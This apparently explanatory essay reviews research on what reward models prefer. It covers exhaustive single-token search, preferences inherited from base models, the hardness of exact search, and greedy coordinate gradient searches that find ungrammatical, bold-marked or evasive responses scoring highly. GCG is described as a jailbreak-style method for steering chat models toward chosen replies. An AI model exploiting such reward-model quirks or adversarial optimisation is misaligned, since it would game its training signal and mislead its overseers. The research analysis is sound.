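The team's explanation is that these words appeared mostly in rejected training responses. Something similar has happened in hate-speech detection, where classifiers have flagged harmless sentences containing words such as "mosque" because their training data paired those words with abuse. The team couldn't easily confirm its explanation for reward models, since developers document their training data poorly.

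One way to test the explanation is to look for the imbalance in the data. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) did this for other features, such as length, by analysing the training data of widely used reward models. It also measured each feature's effect by changing only that feature in a response, for instance by padding a concise answer with redundant phrases. Across the features tested, the models' preferences conflicted with those of most human judges in 39.4% of comparisons. Counting how often chosen and rejected responses mention each group would test the explanation for identity terms in the same way.

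A one-word answer gives a reward model no context for an identity term, so the effect might disappear in full sentences. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) tested longer text but varied the prompt instead of the response. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a later reward model, scored the same response after each of two prompts that differed only in a demographic detail. The response scored systematically higher when the prompt mentioned a white or male person.

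A gap in scores between two prompts doesn't by itself change what a policy learns, because group relative policy optimisation compares only responses to the same prompt. But the reward model also gave higher scores to content tailored to the prompt, so training on those scores would reward a policy for answering different groups differently.

### Comparison with language-model probabilities

A language model also ranks its whole vocabulary, by how probable each token is as the next one. Christian's team listed these rankings for ten Gemma language models, with and without training to follow instructions. Most ranked "The" or "I" at or near the top. "The" can rank high as the first word of a longer answer, because many good answers begin with it, while the reward model in this test scored each token as a complete response.

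The meaningful words differed too. "God", "Pizza" and "Chocolate" ranked high in the base models but not in their instruction-tuned versions or in the reward models. Adding the reward scores for "best" and "worst" had put answers like "Depends" at the top and taboo words at the bottom, but adding the log-probabilities did neither. When the team subtracted one log-probability from the other, the newer and larger Gemma models produced something close to the reward models' scale from love to despair.

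### Agency and communion

Christian and colleagues returned to the contrast between "LOVE" and "freedom" in January 2026. A difference between two models on one prompt could be an accident, so they tested the same ten reward models on 54 prompts. Half asked for the best thing and half for the worst, in every combination of three adjectives, three endings ("ever", "in the world", "of all time") and three ways of asking for one word. They measured values with a dictionary of words for agency (the pursuit of individual goals) and communion (relationships with other people).

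Under positive prompts, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma-based models did. Cohen's d was 0.40 to 0.43, meaning the two averages were about 0.4 standard deviations apart. For two bell-shaped distributions that far apart, a random draw from the higher one exceeds a random draw from the lower one about 61% of the time. Under negative prompts the pattern reversed, and the Gemma-based models ranked agency words higher. It would not have reversed if the models had scored certain words higher whatever the question.

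The highest-scoring tokens also differed between the two families. On average, the top ten included five communion words and no agency words in the Gemma-based models, and 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words in the Llama-based models. Communion words outnumbered agency words in both families, but by a wider margin in the Gemma-based models.

The researchers also tested a dictionary of moral words. Under positive prompts, the Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher than the Gemma-based models did, and words about care, loyalty and sanctity lower. Only the difference for care reversed under negative prompts. The differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity kept the same direction, which makes them harder to interpret as differences in values.

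### Tracing the difference to the base models

If the reward models inherited this difference, the base models should show it too. Christian and colleagues compared the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave to agency and communion nouns, and found the same pattern, including the reversal under negative prompts. It appeared in both the instruction-tuned and the pretrained-only versions.

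They then treated the difference between two language models as a reward model in its own right. The idea comes from the mathematics of training with a KL penalty. The ideal result of such training is a policy that gives response y the probability

π₂(y | x) = π₁(y | x) · e^(β r(x, y)) / Z(x).

Here π₁ is the starting model, β sets how strongly the score counts against the penalty, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

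r(x, y) = (1/β) · log(π₂(y | x) / π₁(y | x)) + a constant for each prompt.

One can therefore work out the scores that would have turned any language model into any other. The researchers called these scores an implicit reward and could use them to rank every token the two models' vocabularies share.

The raw formula can give a very large value to a token that neither model would ever write. If one model gives a junk token a probability of 10⁻²⁰ and the other gives it 10⁻¹², the logarithm of the ratio is about 18. The researchers corrected this by multiplying the log-ratio by the average of the two probabilities, which brings the junk token's value almost to zero. A token whose probability rises from 0.1 to 0.5 gets 0.3 × log 5, or about 0.48. To check the measure, they trained Gemma 2 2B to answer with ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "hierarchy". When they compared the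 model before and after training, those ten words filled the top ten places.

"Freedom" scored highest of about 85,500 shared tokens for the change from Gemma 2 2B to Llama 3.2 3B, at 0.504. A formatting mark scored lowest, at −0.506, followed by "Love", at −0.386. The researchers repeated the comparison for 21 combinations of Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models with up to 70 billion parameters. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in every one, and the gap mostly grew with model size. This is strong evidence that the difference existed before anyone trained a reward model, at least for this prompt.

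### How much preference data removes the difference

Finally, Christian and colleagues tested whether enough preference data can overwrite what a reward model inherits. They trained reward models from the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, with identical settings and the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. They used a Skywork dataset of about 77,000 preference pairs and subsets of Unified Feedback with about 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 pairs. They saved a copy of each reward model every 1,000 training steps and ran the exhaustive one-token search on it.

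With the Skywork data, the gap between the two models was widest at the start and narrowed over the first four saved copies. The Gemma model's scores rose for agency words such as "choice" and fell for communion words such as "neighbors", while the Llama model's scores rose for "families" and fell for "accuracy". The ranks of agency and communion words stabilised about a third of the way through training, but a gap between the models remained.

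More data reduced the difference between the Llama and Gemma models, and the choice of dataset mattered little. The researchers estimated that it takes roughly 100,000 pairs or more to mitigate the difference. That estimate covers only two small base models and two kinds of words, and it doesn't hold for every base model. The reward model trained from Qwen2.5-3B favoured communion words even more than the Gemma model did, and with the Skywork data its gap didn't narrow at all, even after training on the largest subset.

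The top tokens at the end of the Skywork training also varied widely between models. The highest-scoring token was "Wonder" for the Gemma model and "groot" for the Llama model. The Qwen model's highest-scoring answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" was "ERCHANTABILITY", a fragment of a word from software licence disclaimers.

A large gap can also remain after training on far more data. The researchers plotted results for the Generalizable Reward Models, the family that includes the "LOVE" and "freedom" models, and the Gemma and Llama versions still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 preference pairs. However, the developers of these models had kept the part of the network that predicts the next token and added a training term that preserves its ability to write text, which may also have preserved the base model's preferences. Because the data and the training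 method both differed from the researchers' own runs, the comparison can't separate their effects.

The base model's influence extends to full-length responses. *RewardBench 2* (2025) compared how reward models rank responses from different language models and found that they had a slight tendency to rank their own base model's responses higher than other reward models did. Reward models trained on the Tulu preference data, which include responses from a Tulu model, also favoured Tulu responses more than those trained on Skywork data did. The base model's effect remained after the researchers separated the reward models by training data.

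## Why exhaustive search stops after one or two tokens

Scoring every one-token response takes minutes. Each further token multiplies the number of candidates by the size of the vocabulary, so the same method takes years for two tokens and hundreds of thousands of years for three. An exact method can sometimes find the best candidate among too many to try by ruling out most of them without scoring them, but the known methods of this kind don't work on reward models of realistic size.

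### Counting the candidates

A vocabulary of V tokens gives Vⁿ sequences of n tokens. The table uses Gemma 2's vocabulary of 256,000 tokens and an assumed speed of 1,000 scores a second on one machine.

| Tokens | Sequences | One machine | 10,000 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256,000 | 4 minutes | under a second |
| 2 | 6.6 × 10¹⁰ | 2 years | 2 hours |
| 3 | 1.7 × 10¹⁶ | 530,000 years | 53 years |
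| 4 | 4.3 × 10²¹ | 136 billion years | 14 million years |
| 19 | 6 × 10¹⁰² | 2 × 10⁹² years | 2 × 10⁸⁸ years |

The assumed rate is reasonable for a small reward model. A forward pass takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so a model with 2 billion parameters needs about 88 billion operations to process 22 tokens of prompt and response. A chip that sustains 100 trillion operations a second can run about 1,100 of these passes a second. A model with 27 billion parameters, like the largest that Christian and colleagues tested, would be 13 or 14 times slower, and scoring all its token pairs would take 28 years on one machine.

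If renting a machine costs $2 an hour (also an assumption), scoring all pairs for one prompt and one reward model costs about $36,000, and scoring all triples costs about $9.3 billion. Christian and colleagues were right to rule out exhaustive search for three tokens or more, but a well-funded group could score every pair for a small model.

### What faster computation changes

Batching runs many candidates through the network together, which uses more of the chip's capacity. The assumed rate already includes this speedup, so batching would not shorten the search further.

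Caching can save more. Llama and Gemma process text from left to right, so their internal results for the prompt don't depend on the response. A program can compute these results once and reuse them for every candidate, and it can do the same with the first token for all pairs that share it. Scoring a pair after a 20-token prompt normally requires processing 22 positions, but caching reduces this to little more than one. At best this cuts the time for all pairs on one machine from two years to about five weeks, and for all triples on 10,000 machines from 53 years to just over two. The triples would then cost about $400 million. But every candidate still needs at least one position of its own, so the work can't fall below Vⁿ positions. Four tokens would therefore take 10,000 machines more than 500,000 years even with caching.

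A smaller vocabulary helps more as sequences get longer. Llama 3's is half the size of Gemma 2's, which divides the number of pairs by four and the number of triples by eight. With 32,000 tokens, pairs would take 12 days on one machine, and triples would take 38 days on 10,000 machines. Another option is to search only some of a reward model's tokens. With a list of 10,000 common English words, 10,000 machines could score all the triples in 28 hours. However, this would find only the best sequence of common words, and the extremes may lie outside that list, as most of the Llama 3B model's lowest-scoring single tokens did.

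Even with these savings, a computer would have to be 256,000 times faster to search sequences one token longer in the same time.

Random sampling takes little compute, but it gives very little information about the maximum score. Suppose someone scores a million random triples and notes the highest score. With 95% confidence, at most about three in every million possible triples score higher. There are 1.7 × 10¹⁶ possible triples, so about 50 billion could still score higher, and the sample gives no information about how high they score.

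### Discarding branches in translation

An exact search can skip a group of candidates if it can prove that none of them beats the best one found so far. *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) applied this to machine translation. The model had a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, which allows more 20-token translations than there are atoms in the observable universe. The search still found the most probable translation for each of 2,169 English sentences.

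A translation model gives each token a probability that depends on the source sentence x and the tokens before it. The probability of the whole translation y is the product of these, so its logarithm is a sum:

log P(y | x) = log P(y₁ | x) + log P(y₂ | x, y₁) + …

Every probability is below 1, so every term is negative and each extra token lowers the total. The search uses this as follows:

1. Run a beam search over partial translations to get a good complete one. Call its log-probability γ.
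2. Build other translations one token at a time, following each branch to its end before starting the next.
3. When the total for a partial translation falls below γ, drop it and all its continuations.
4. When a complete translation has a total above γ, raise γ to that total.

When no branches are left, the best translation found is certain to be the best overall. Suppose γ corresponds to a probability of 0.1, and a branch begins with two tokens whose probabilities are 0.3 and 0.2. Their product is 0.06, so no continuation can reach 0.1. The search therefore skips the whole branch, which contains about 10⁸¹ translations of 20 tokens.

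Beam search, which is approximate, missed the most probable translation for 57.7% of the sentences when it kept ten partial translations at a time. Keeping 100 took ten times as long and still missed it for 53.6%. Exact search showed that the model's most probable translation was empty for 51.8% of the sentences.

Long translations tend to have low probabilities because the model multiplies the probabilities of their tokens. If a good translation has 20 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.8, the whole translation has a probability of 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2%. An empty translation with a probability of 2% ranks higher. For almost every source sentence of more than 40 tokens, the model's most probable translation was empty.

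Beam search that kept ten partial translations at a time never returned an empty one, so its errors had hidden this flaw in the model. An approximate search of a reward model could hide a similar flaw if it misses the sequences that would best reveal it.

The method needs a high γ from the start. When Stahlberg and Byrne required translations to be longer than a quarter of the source sentence, γ was lower, so the search could drop fewer branches. They stopped the search on any sentence that took more than a day on one processor, and it finished for only 73% of the test set.

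It also depends on the total falling with every token. Some translation systems add a bonus for each word or divide the log-probability by the length, so a longer translation can score higher than its own beginning. Stahlberg and Byrne handled division by length with a separate γ for each length. Dividing by the length doesn't change the order of translations of equal length, so the original rule still works among them.

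### Why this fails for reward models

A reward model scores the complete response, so the score isn't a running total, and one more token can raise or lower it sharply.

A search that drops every beginning scoring below the best answer so far could easily drop the beginning of the best answer, because later tokens can change the score by several points. For the question about the greatest thing ever, the Gemma 2B model's highest score for a single token is 4.594. When Christian and colleagues searched for answers of two and three tokens, the highest score they found was 9.445. The first token of that answer can score at most 4.594 by itself, so the later tokens added at least 4.85 points. The lowest single-token score is −9.625, and the lowest they found for two- and three-token answers was −12.586, so the later tokens took away at least 2.96 points.

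Better training wouldn't remove these jumps, because a reward model can't score complete answers accurately unless later words can overturn the score of earlier ones. For example, "Mixing bleach and ammonia is safe" is a dangerous answer, but adding "only in a chemistry joke, never at home" changes what it tells the reader to do.

Pruning would still be possible with an upper limit on the score that any continuation of a given beginning can reach. If that limit were below the best score so far, the search could safely drop the beginning. Many reward models have a crude limit. Llama and Gemma rescale the numbers at each position before the final layer, so a linear scoring layer has a largest possible output. But this limit is the same for every beginning, so it never rules one out. A useful limit would have to be much tighter and vary with the beginning.

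### Exact methods for neural networks

Some exact methods for verifying neural networks don't enumerate inputs. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) applies one to networks that advise an aircraft how to avoid a collision. Their inputs, such as distance and speed, vary continuously, so nobody could test every one.

Reluplex relies on the networks' use of ReLU units. A ReLU passes on a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into 0. Once each unit is fixed to one of these two cases, the network becomes linear, and the standard simplex algorithm can check whether any input gives a particular output. With n units there are 2ⁿ combinations to check. Reluplex doesn't split a unit into its two cases until it has to, and many units never need to be split.

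Each network had 300 ReLU units, which can be active or inactive in about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations. Katz and colleagues still proved several properties of the networks, for example that one always outputs "no conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. This property covers infinitely many inputs, so the proof shows that an exact answer can be possible even when checking every input is not.

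*Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains that Reluplex can still need exponentially many splits in the worst case. Reward models are also much larger, with hundreds of thousands of nonlinear units per token in one built on Gemma 2. The outputs of these units follow smooth curves instead of two straight pieces, and the attention layers, which combine information from different positions, add further nonlinear steps. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) reports that only a few works address verifying transformers, the type of network behind Llama, Gemma and the reward models built on them.

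### How hard the problem is in general

Complexity theory studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the size of the problem. It mostly deals with yes-or-no questions, and a natural one for the highest-scoring sequence is whether any sequence of n tokens scores at least c.

Anyone who could answer this yes-or-no question quickly could also find the best sequence quickly. If the score is a 16-bit number, asking the question with 16 different values of c is enough to find the maximum. The next step is to ask whether the maximum is still possible when the first token comes from one half of the vocabulary, and to keep halving until one token remains. Repeating this for each position takes 18 questions per token, or 342 for 19 tokens.

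Katz and colleagues proved that questions like this are NP-complete for ReLU networks. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions are quick to check. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, because a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in the class. They start from a logic puzzle with n conditions, each requiring at least one of three statements to be true, and show how to build a network whose output reaches n only if its input solves the puzzle. A fast way to tell whether a network's output can reach a threshold would therefore solve any such puzzle quickly.

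Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, asked the same question about transformers that take in a sequence and return one number. The answer depends on what limits apply:

| Length of the input | Arithmetic | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | Exact, or with precision that grows slowly with length | Undecidable |
| At most n, with n written as n marks | Any | NP-complete |
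| At most n, with n written in binary | Any | NEXPTIME-complete |
| No limit | Fixed number of bits | Decidable, but NEXPTIME-hard |

"Undecidable" means that no algorithm gives the right answer in every case. NEXPTIME is like NP except that checking a solution may take exponential time. The two rows with a length limit differ only in how they measure the size of the problem. A limit of one million can be written in 20 binary digits, but reading a million-token candidate takes a very long time relative to 20 digits. The NP-complete row applies to a search over sequences of 19 tokens.

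The proofs use tiling puzzles, which have rules about which tiles can be next to each other. For any such puzzle, Sälzer and colleagues build a transformer that accepts a sequence of tiles only if it describes a valid arrangement. Finding an input the transformer accepts therefore means solving the puzzle.

The definition of a reward model's score sets no length limit, so one could also ask for the highest score at any length. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, proved that deciding whether a simplified transformer with fixed precision accepts any string is EXPSPACE-complete. EXPSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with an exponential amount of memory, and it includes NEXPTIME. They also show that the shortest accepted string can be roughly 2 to the power of 2ᴺ symbols long for a transformer whose size grows in proportion to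 N. For N = 10, that is about 10³⁰⁸ symbols. So for transformers in general, checking every short response can't rule out a long one that behaves quite differently.

These results describe the worst case across a family of networks, including ones that researchers built to encode puzzles, so a particular trained reward model could be much easier to search. Strictly speaking, the theory doesn't classify a single model with a fixed input length, because the problem size doesn't grow. The hardness proofs also use a form of attention in which each position takes information only from the positions that match it best. Real models use softmax attention, which takes a weighted average over all visible positions, and Sälzer and colleagues left open whether their hardness results hold for it.

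### P versus NP and the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Nobody has proved whether NP-complete problems have fast algorithms, which is the P versus NP question. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, a December 2026 post on the Computational Complexity blog, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow writes that he expects the answer to be no and doesn't expect to see a proof. He also explains that an answer might not settle practical cases, because algorithms that are fast in the theoretical sense could still be too slow to use, and existing programs may do well on the problems people care about even if no such algorithms exist.

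Until October 2026, theorists could work with a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999. Under this hypothesis, every algorithm for 3-SAT, the logic puzzle with three statements per condition, needs at least 2^(cn) steps for n variables, where c is some fixed positive number. If that were true, finding k people who are all friends with each other in a network of n people would take roughly nᵏ steps, essentially as many as trying every group. Choosing n tokens from a vocabulary of V looks similar, so theorists might have hoped to show in the same way that no method does much better than Vⁿ in general.

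AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic independently refuted the hypothesis. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core of the paper's algorithm without human input. Arguments that rest on the hypothesis therefore no longer prove their conclusions. Those conclusions could still be true, as Fortnow points out in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), but they need another proof.

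The refutation doesn't make any search faster in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the faster of the two versions of OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the programs people already use for such puzzles.

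A fast 3-SAT algorithm would suit this problem badly anyway. Specifying 19 tokens from a vocabulary of 256,000 takes only 342 binary digits, but turning the search into a 3-SAT puzzle would require writing the reward model's arithmetic as logical conditions, with variables for the intermediate results. A model with 2 billion parameters does about 38 billion multiplications on 19 tokens, so the puzzle would have trillions of variables. The new algorithms' running time is exponential in a number only somewhat smaller than that, so they would take far longer than trying all 2³⁴² settings of the digits. Fortnow describes the same obstacle for other problems in NP, such as finding the shortest route through a list of cities.

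No known method can search a reward model exactly over responses of ordinary length, though there is no proof that exact search is impossible.

### Checking every single-token swap

Exhaustive search can still answer some smaller questions, such as whether changing any single token would raise a sequence's score. Suppose a search has produced a high-scoring sequence of 19 tokens. Each position can take any of 255,999 other tokens, which gives about 4.9 million neighbouring sequences. One machine can score them all in 81 minutes. If none scores higher, the sequence is a local optimum, which GCG can't establish by itself. If one does, the search stopped too early and can continue from there.

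Checking every double swap is much harder but still possible. With Gemma 2's vocabulary there are about 11 trillion of them, which would take one machine 355 years or 10,000 machines 13 days. If no double swap improved a sequence, it would be the best of all the sequences within two swaps of it. However, those 11 trillion sequences are only about one in 5 × 10⁸⁹ of all sequences of that length.

The same arithmetic applies whenever most of a response stays fixed. One machine needs about four minutes to find the best word to complete a given sentence, or the best token to add at the end of a given answer. With two free positions, it needs two years, however long the rest of the response is.

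### Checking a chosen list

An exhaustive search can also cover a prepared list of candidates of any type, including whole sentences. It is certain to find the highest- and lowest-scoring candidates on the list. One machine can score about 86 million candidates in a day, though longer ones take more time.

Christian and colleagues did this with about 7,500 items from EloEverything, a website that shows visitors a pair of things, people, or concepts from Wikipedia and asks which they rank higher. The site turns these choices into ratings with the Elo system from chess. The data included 1.8 million comparisons by 12,515 users. The items averaged about two words each and included "Sliced bread" and "Freedom of the press", so the one-token search could not cover many of them. The team used the prompt "What one single thing, person, or concept is the greatest ever?" and scored every item as an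 answer with each of the ten reward models.

The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between the models and the website's users averaged 0.29 and ranged from 0.22 to 0.39. Between pairs of models, it averaged 0.55. If we ignore ties, a model and the users put about 65% of item pairs in the same order, and two models did so for about 78%, compared with 50% by chance.

Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first, one ranked "Sports bra" first, and another ranked the book title "Gödel, Escher, Bach" first. The users ranked "Universe" first and "Electronics" 78th, while the models' average ranks for them were 320 and 3,966. In general, the models ranked feelings higher than the users did, and nature and technology lower.

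Some of this disagreement may come from the set-up. Website users choose which item they "rank higher", which could mean more important, more enjoyable or more admirable, while the models had to name the greatest. Users also saw pictures, and they were volunteers who don't represent the public. Some human rankings are unreliable because the number of comparisons per item varied widely, from 3,195 for "Evolution" to only 6 for the rapper Mac Miller. The differences between models are easier to interpret, since all ten had the same prompt and the same list.

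The team also reported that the models' rankings matched users' rankings more closely on the users' top 100 items (τ = 0.19) than on their bottom 100 (τ = 0.08). Users ranked "The Holocaust" last, and most models ranked it substantially higher. This fits the team's view that reward models distinguish less well among bad answers. But both correlations are low partly because items within a group of 100 are close together in the ranking. For two unrelated rankings of 100 items, τ has a standard deviation of about 0.07, so the gap between 0.19 and 0.08 is weak evidence of a real difference.

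## 2025: searching for longer responses with greedy coordinate gradient

For answers longer than one token, Christian and colleagues replaced exhaustive search with greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which improves a sequence by swapping one token at a time. They ran it on one reward model, the Gemma 2B model that scores "LOVE" highest of all single tokens. The search found a three-token answer that scores almost five points above "LOVE" and strings of code that score lower than any single token. GCG can't show how close these results are to the highest and lowest possible scores.

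### A loss based on a target score

Zou and colleagues designed GCG to change part of a prompt until a chat model gave a chosen reply. Christian's team kept the prompt fixed and let the search change the response instead. The software they adapted minimises a loss, so they needed one that gets smaller as the score moves in the right direction. They used the squared error

L(y) = (r(x, y) − t)²,

where r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x, and t is a target score.

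If t is higher than any score the search can reach, a higher score always means a smaller loss. With a target of 20, responses that score 4, 6 and 9 have losses of 256, 196 and 121. The search keeps the one that scores 9, just as it would if it compared the scores directly. The shortlist of replacement tokens stays the same too. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss is

∇L = 2(r − t)∇r.

The factor 2(r − t) is negative, so the tokens predicted to lower the loss the most are also those predicted to raise the score the most.

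A target score that responses can reach stops the search early. With a target of 5, the same three responses have losses of 1, 1 and 16. The search would reject the one that scores 9 and treat the other two as equally good. At a score of exactly 5, the loss and its gradient are both zero, so no replacement could lower the loss. A search for low scores needs a target below every reachable score for the same reasons.

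The paper doesn't give the target score. The highest scores it reports for the two positive questions all lie between 8.2 and 9.7. A target of 10 would produce such a ceiling, but the reward model may not score responses to these questions much higher anyway. Anyone who reruns the code can calculate the target of an upward search as t = r + √L, because the code saves the score r and the loss L at every step.

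A very distant target can also cause numerical problems. The code's example loads the reward model in float16, a 16-bit number format whose largest value is 65,504. If the program also computed the loss in float16, the loss would overflow once the score was 256 points from the target. With a target of 100 and scores near 9, rounding would give some scores up to 0.04 points apart the same loss.

### Avoiding sequences already tried

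The original GCG tends to loop on short sequences. With two tokens and a shortlist of 256 for each position, a step has only 512 candidates, so the search soon returns to sequences it has already scored. *Faster-GCG* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) proposed several changes to the method, which Christian's team found especially important for sequences of two to five tokens.

The most important change is that the search records every sequence it scores and never scores it again. In the earlier three-token example, the search kept stepping from AAA to a sequence with one B and back. With AAA on the record, it has to go on to a sequence with two Bs, and from there it finds BBB, which scores highest. But the record also rules out sequences that the search scored and didn't move to, and one of those could be on the only route to a better sequence.

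Li and colleagues tested their method as an attack on a chat model, removing one of its changes at a time. Removing the record lowered the success rate the most, from 34% to 14%.

The second change penalizes replacement tokens whose embeddings are far from the current token's, because the first-order estimate is least reliable there. In a revised version of the paper, Li and colleagues compared the estimates for shortlisted tokens with the true changes in the loss. Plain GCG's estimates scored 0.044 on a scale where 0 means no agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, and the penalty raised this to 0.285. *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling* (2024) likewise calls the gradient "by no means an accurate estimation" of the resulting loss.

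With this penalty, the target affects the search even when it can't be reached. The gradient of the loss contains the factor 2(r − t), where r is the score and t is the target, but the penalty doesn't. At a score of 9, the size of this factor is 2 for a target of 10 and 182 for a target of 100. The penalty therefore dominates when the target is close, restricting the search to tokens similar to the current ones, and has almost no effect when the target is distant.

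The third change is to score the best-ranked candidates instead of a random sample of the shortlist. Without random sampling, the search gives the same result every time it starts from the same string, so another run is informative only if it starts from a different one.

### Starting strings and settings

The starting string sets the length of the result. For short answers, the team started from "x x" or "x x x". For long ones, they used a row of x's, a list of the single tokens the model scored highest, or the 19-token text "There is no objectively best thing ever. It's subjective. Everyone has their own preferences."

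The team released its code as thompsonj's version of *nanoGCG*. The example included with the code runs for 1,000 steps and scores 512 candidates at each step. The total of 512,000 scores is twice the number needed to score every token in Gemma 2's vocabulary once.

The paper doesn't give the settings used for its published results, but at least one must have differed from the software's defaults. The results contain emojis and Chinese characters, which fall outside ASCII (unaccented English letters, digits and common punctuation). According to its documentation, the software excludes tokens with non-ASCII characters unless the user allows them.

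### The highest and lowest scores

The table compares the most extreme scores from these searches with those from the exhaustive one-token search. Only the one-token scores are certain to be the true extremes.

| Question | Tokens | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" | 1 | 4.594 | −9.625 |
| The same | 2 or 3 | 9.445 | −12.586 |
| "What, in one word, is the best thing ever?" | 2 or 3 | 8.297 | −12.383 |
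| "What, in one word, is the worst thing ever?" | 2 or 3 | 4.555 | −12.539 |
| "What is the best thing ever?" | about 19 | 9.680 | −16.969 |
| "What is the worst thing ever?" | about 19 | 7.672 | −15.961 |

The first two rows use the same question, so comparing them shows the effect of one or two extra tokens. The team dropped "in one word" from the question for the long answers, so the increase from 9.445 to 9.680 between the last two rows doesn't measure the effect of 16 more tokens.

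The one-token and multi-token scores also seem to use different number formats. The one-token scores fit bfloat16, while the multi-token scores fit float16, which keeps eleven binary digits instead of eight. For example, the multi-token score 9.445 is the float16 value 9.4453125 rounded to three decimal places, and bfloat16 has no value between 9.4375 and 9.5. Rounding could affect comparisons between close scores, but not a gap of almost five points.

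### Bold marks, emojis and broken grammar

The highest-scoring short answer to the "greatest" question is `** LIFE.`, and `** LOVE **` scores 9.047. In Markdown, the simple markup that chatbots use, two asterisks on each side of a word make it bold, but `** LIFE.` has no closing pair.

Most of the score of `** LIFE.` comes from the asterisks and the full stop. "LIFE" alone isn't among the model's top 22 tokens, so it scores at most 3.859, and the extra marks add at least 5.5 points. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that difference means a judge would prefer `** LIFE.` to "LIFE" more than 99% of the time, which is probably a stronger preference than people have about punctuation.

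The reward model may have learned to associate the asterisks with a proper chatbot answer. The team's language-model probabilities for this question offer some support, since the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B, a chat model of the same size, ranks "Love" first and a pair of asterisks second as the start of its answer. If the preference data contained many one-word answers in bold, asterisks would have appeared mostly in sensible replies, and an unformatted word might then look like a fragment.

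Emojis were common in the highest-scoring multi-token answers, as the team points out, but none of the model's top 22 single tokens is an emoji. Like the asterisks, emojis seem to raise the score only in combination with other tokens, which a search of single tokens can't detect.

The long answers are ungrammatical. When the search for the best thing ever started from a row of x's, it reached "Ultimate answer & undervalued: ** authentic Love.** Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!", which scored 9.680. Plain GCG does nothing to favour fluent text, so this result doesn't mean that the reward model prefers broken grammar. Christian's team suggests that the lack of grammar probably distinguishes the reward model from a language model trained on its scores.

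The paper doesn't report the score of an ordinary answer, or even of the sentences about subjectivity that served as a starting string, so 9.680 could be above or below what the model gives a well-written reply. These searches show that the model scores broken text well above its best single tokens, but not that it prefers such text to good answers. Zhang and colleagues later made that comparison for another reward model, using answers from GPT-5.

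Several of the long answers also contain self-praise or congratulations to the reader. One ends "This famous response WINS!" and another ends "congratulations ENJOY dearly bespoke bliss". Any of these words might be left over from an earlier step or kept only because no sampled replacement did better, so their presence alone doesn't show that the reward model rewards boasting or friendliness. Deleting each phrase in turn and scoring what remains, which takes one forward pass per phrase, would show how much each contributes.

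Christian's team compares such strings to the images researchers build to activate parts of a vision network as strongly as possible. Both can suggest which features a network responds to, but each suggestion needs to be tested separately.

### Evasive answers to the "worst" question

When the prompt asks for the worst thing ever, the model gives high scores to answers that avoid naming anything. A search that started from a row of x's reached "PHD HERE Never measurable, debated,& addressed repeatedly. ** This famous response WINS!", which scored 7.523. The highest score, 7.672, came from a search that started from "There is no objectively worst thing ever". The team found that answers stressing subjectivity score well on both the "best" and "worst" questions, but especially on "worst". They suggest that the model avoids negative sentiment even where the question calls for it.

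This theme may have come from the starting strings. The long search that started from the sentences about the best thing ever produced "Perception disqualified no universal best thing ever. It lives ** subjective", followed by the congratulations. If each word and punctuation mark is one token, this result keeps eight of the original 19 tokens in their original places, so the search stayed close to its starting point despite making many changes.

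The row of x's contained no words that could suggest this theme, though, and the search still produced "Never measurable" and "debated". The exhaustive search also supports the theme. When the team added each token's scores for "best" and "worst", "opinion" had the highest total for the Gemma 2B model among the tokens that the Gemma and Llama vocabularies share, and "perspective" and "subjective" were in the top 20.

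The team also observes that the highest scores are generally lower for "worst" than for "best" or "greatest". Scores for different prompts may differ by an arbitrary constant, which makes this comparison less informative, but the constant doesn't affect the gap between the highest and lowest scores for the same question. For the short answers, this gap is 22.0 points for "greatest", 20.7 for "best" and 17.1 for "worst". The model therefore does seem to use a narrower range for "worst", provided that the searches came about equally close to the extremes.

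A tendency not to reward negative answers would explain the narrower range. A more ordinary explanation is that good chatbot replies to such a question probably say that it depends, and raters may have preferred them. One could test between these explanations by comparing the scores of direct, well-written answers, such as a sentence naming genocide, with the score of an equally well-written evasive one.

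### Code and group names at the bottom

The lowest-scoring three-token answer to the "greatest" question is "endphpsetVerticalGroup/*", which joins fragments of programming code. The long low-scoring responses are similar, with names from software libraries and rows of angle brackets. Two of the four also contain the control token that marks the start of a text.

These results don't fit the team's suggestion that the lowest-scoring single tokens reflect training for harmlessness in the Gemma 2B model and for helpfulness in the Llama 3B model, where they were mostly code. With two or more tokens, the Gemma model's lowest-scoring answers are also mainly code. The contrast may therefore have more to do with which tokens score lowest on their own than with what each model learned. Running the same searches on the Llama model, which the team's tables don't cover, would be useful.

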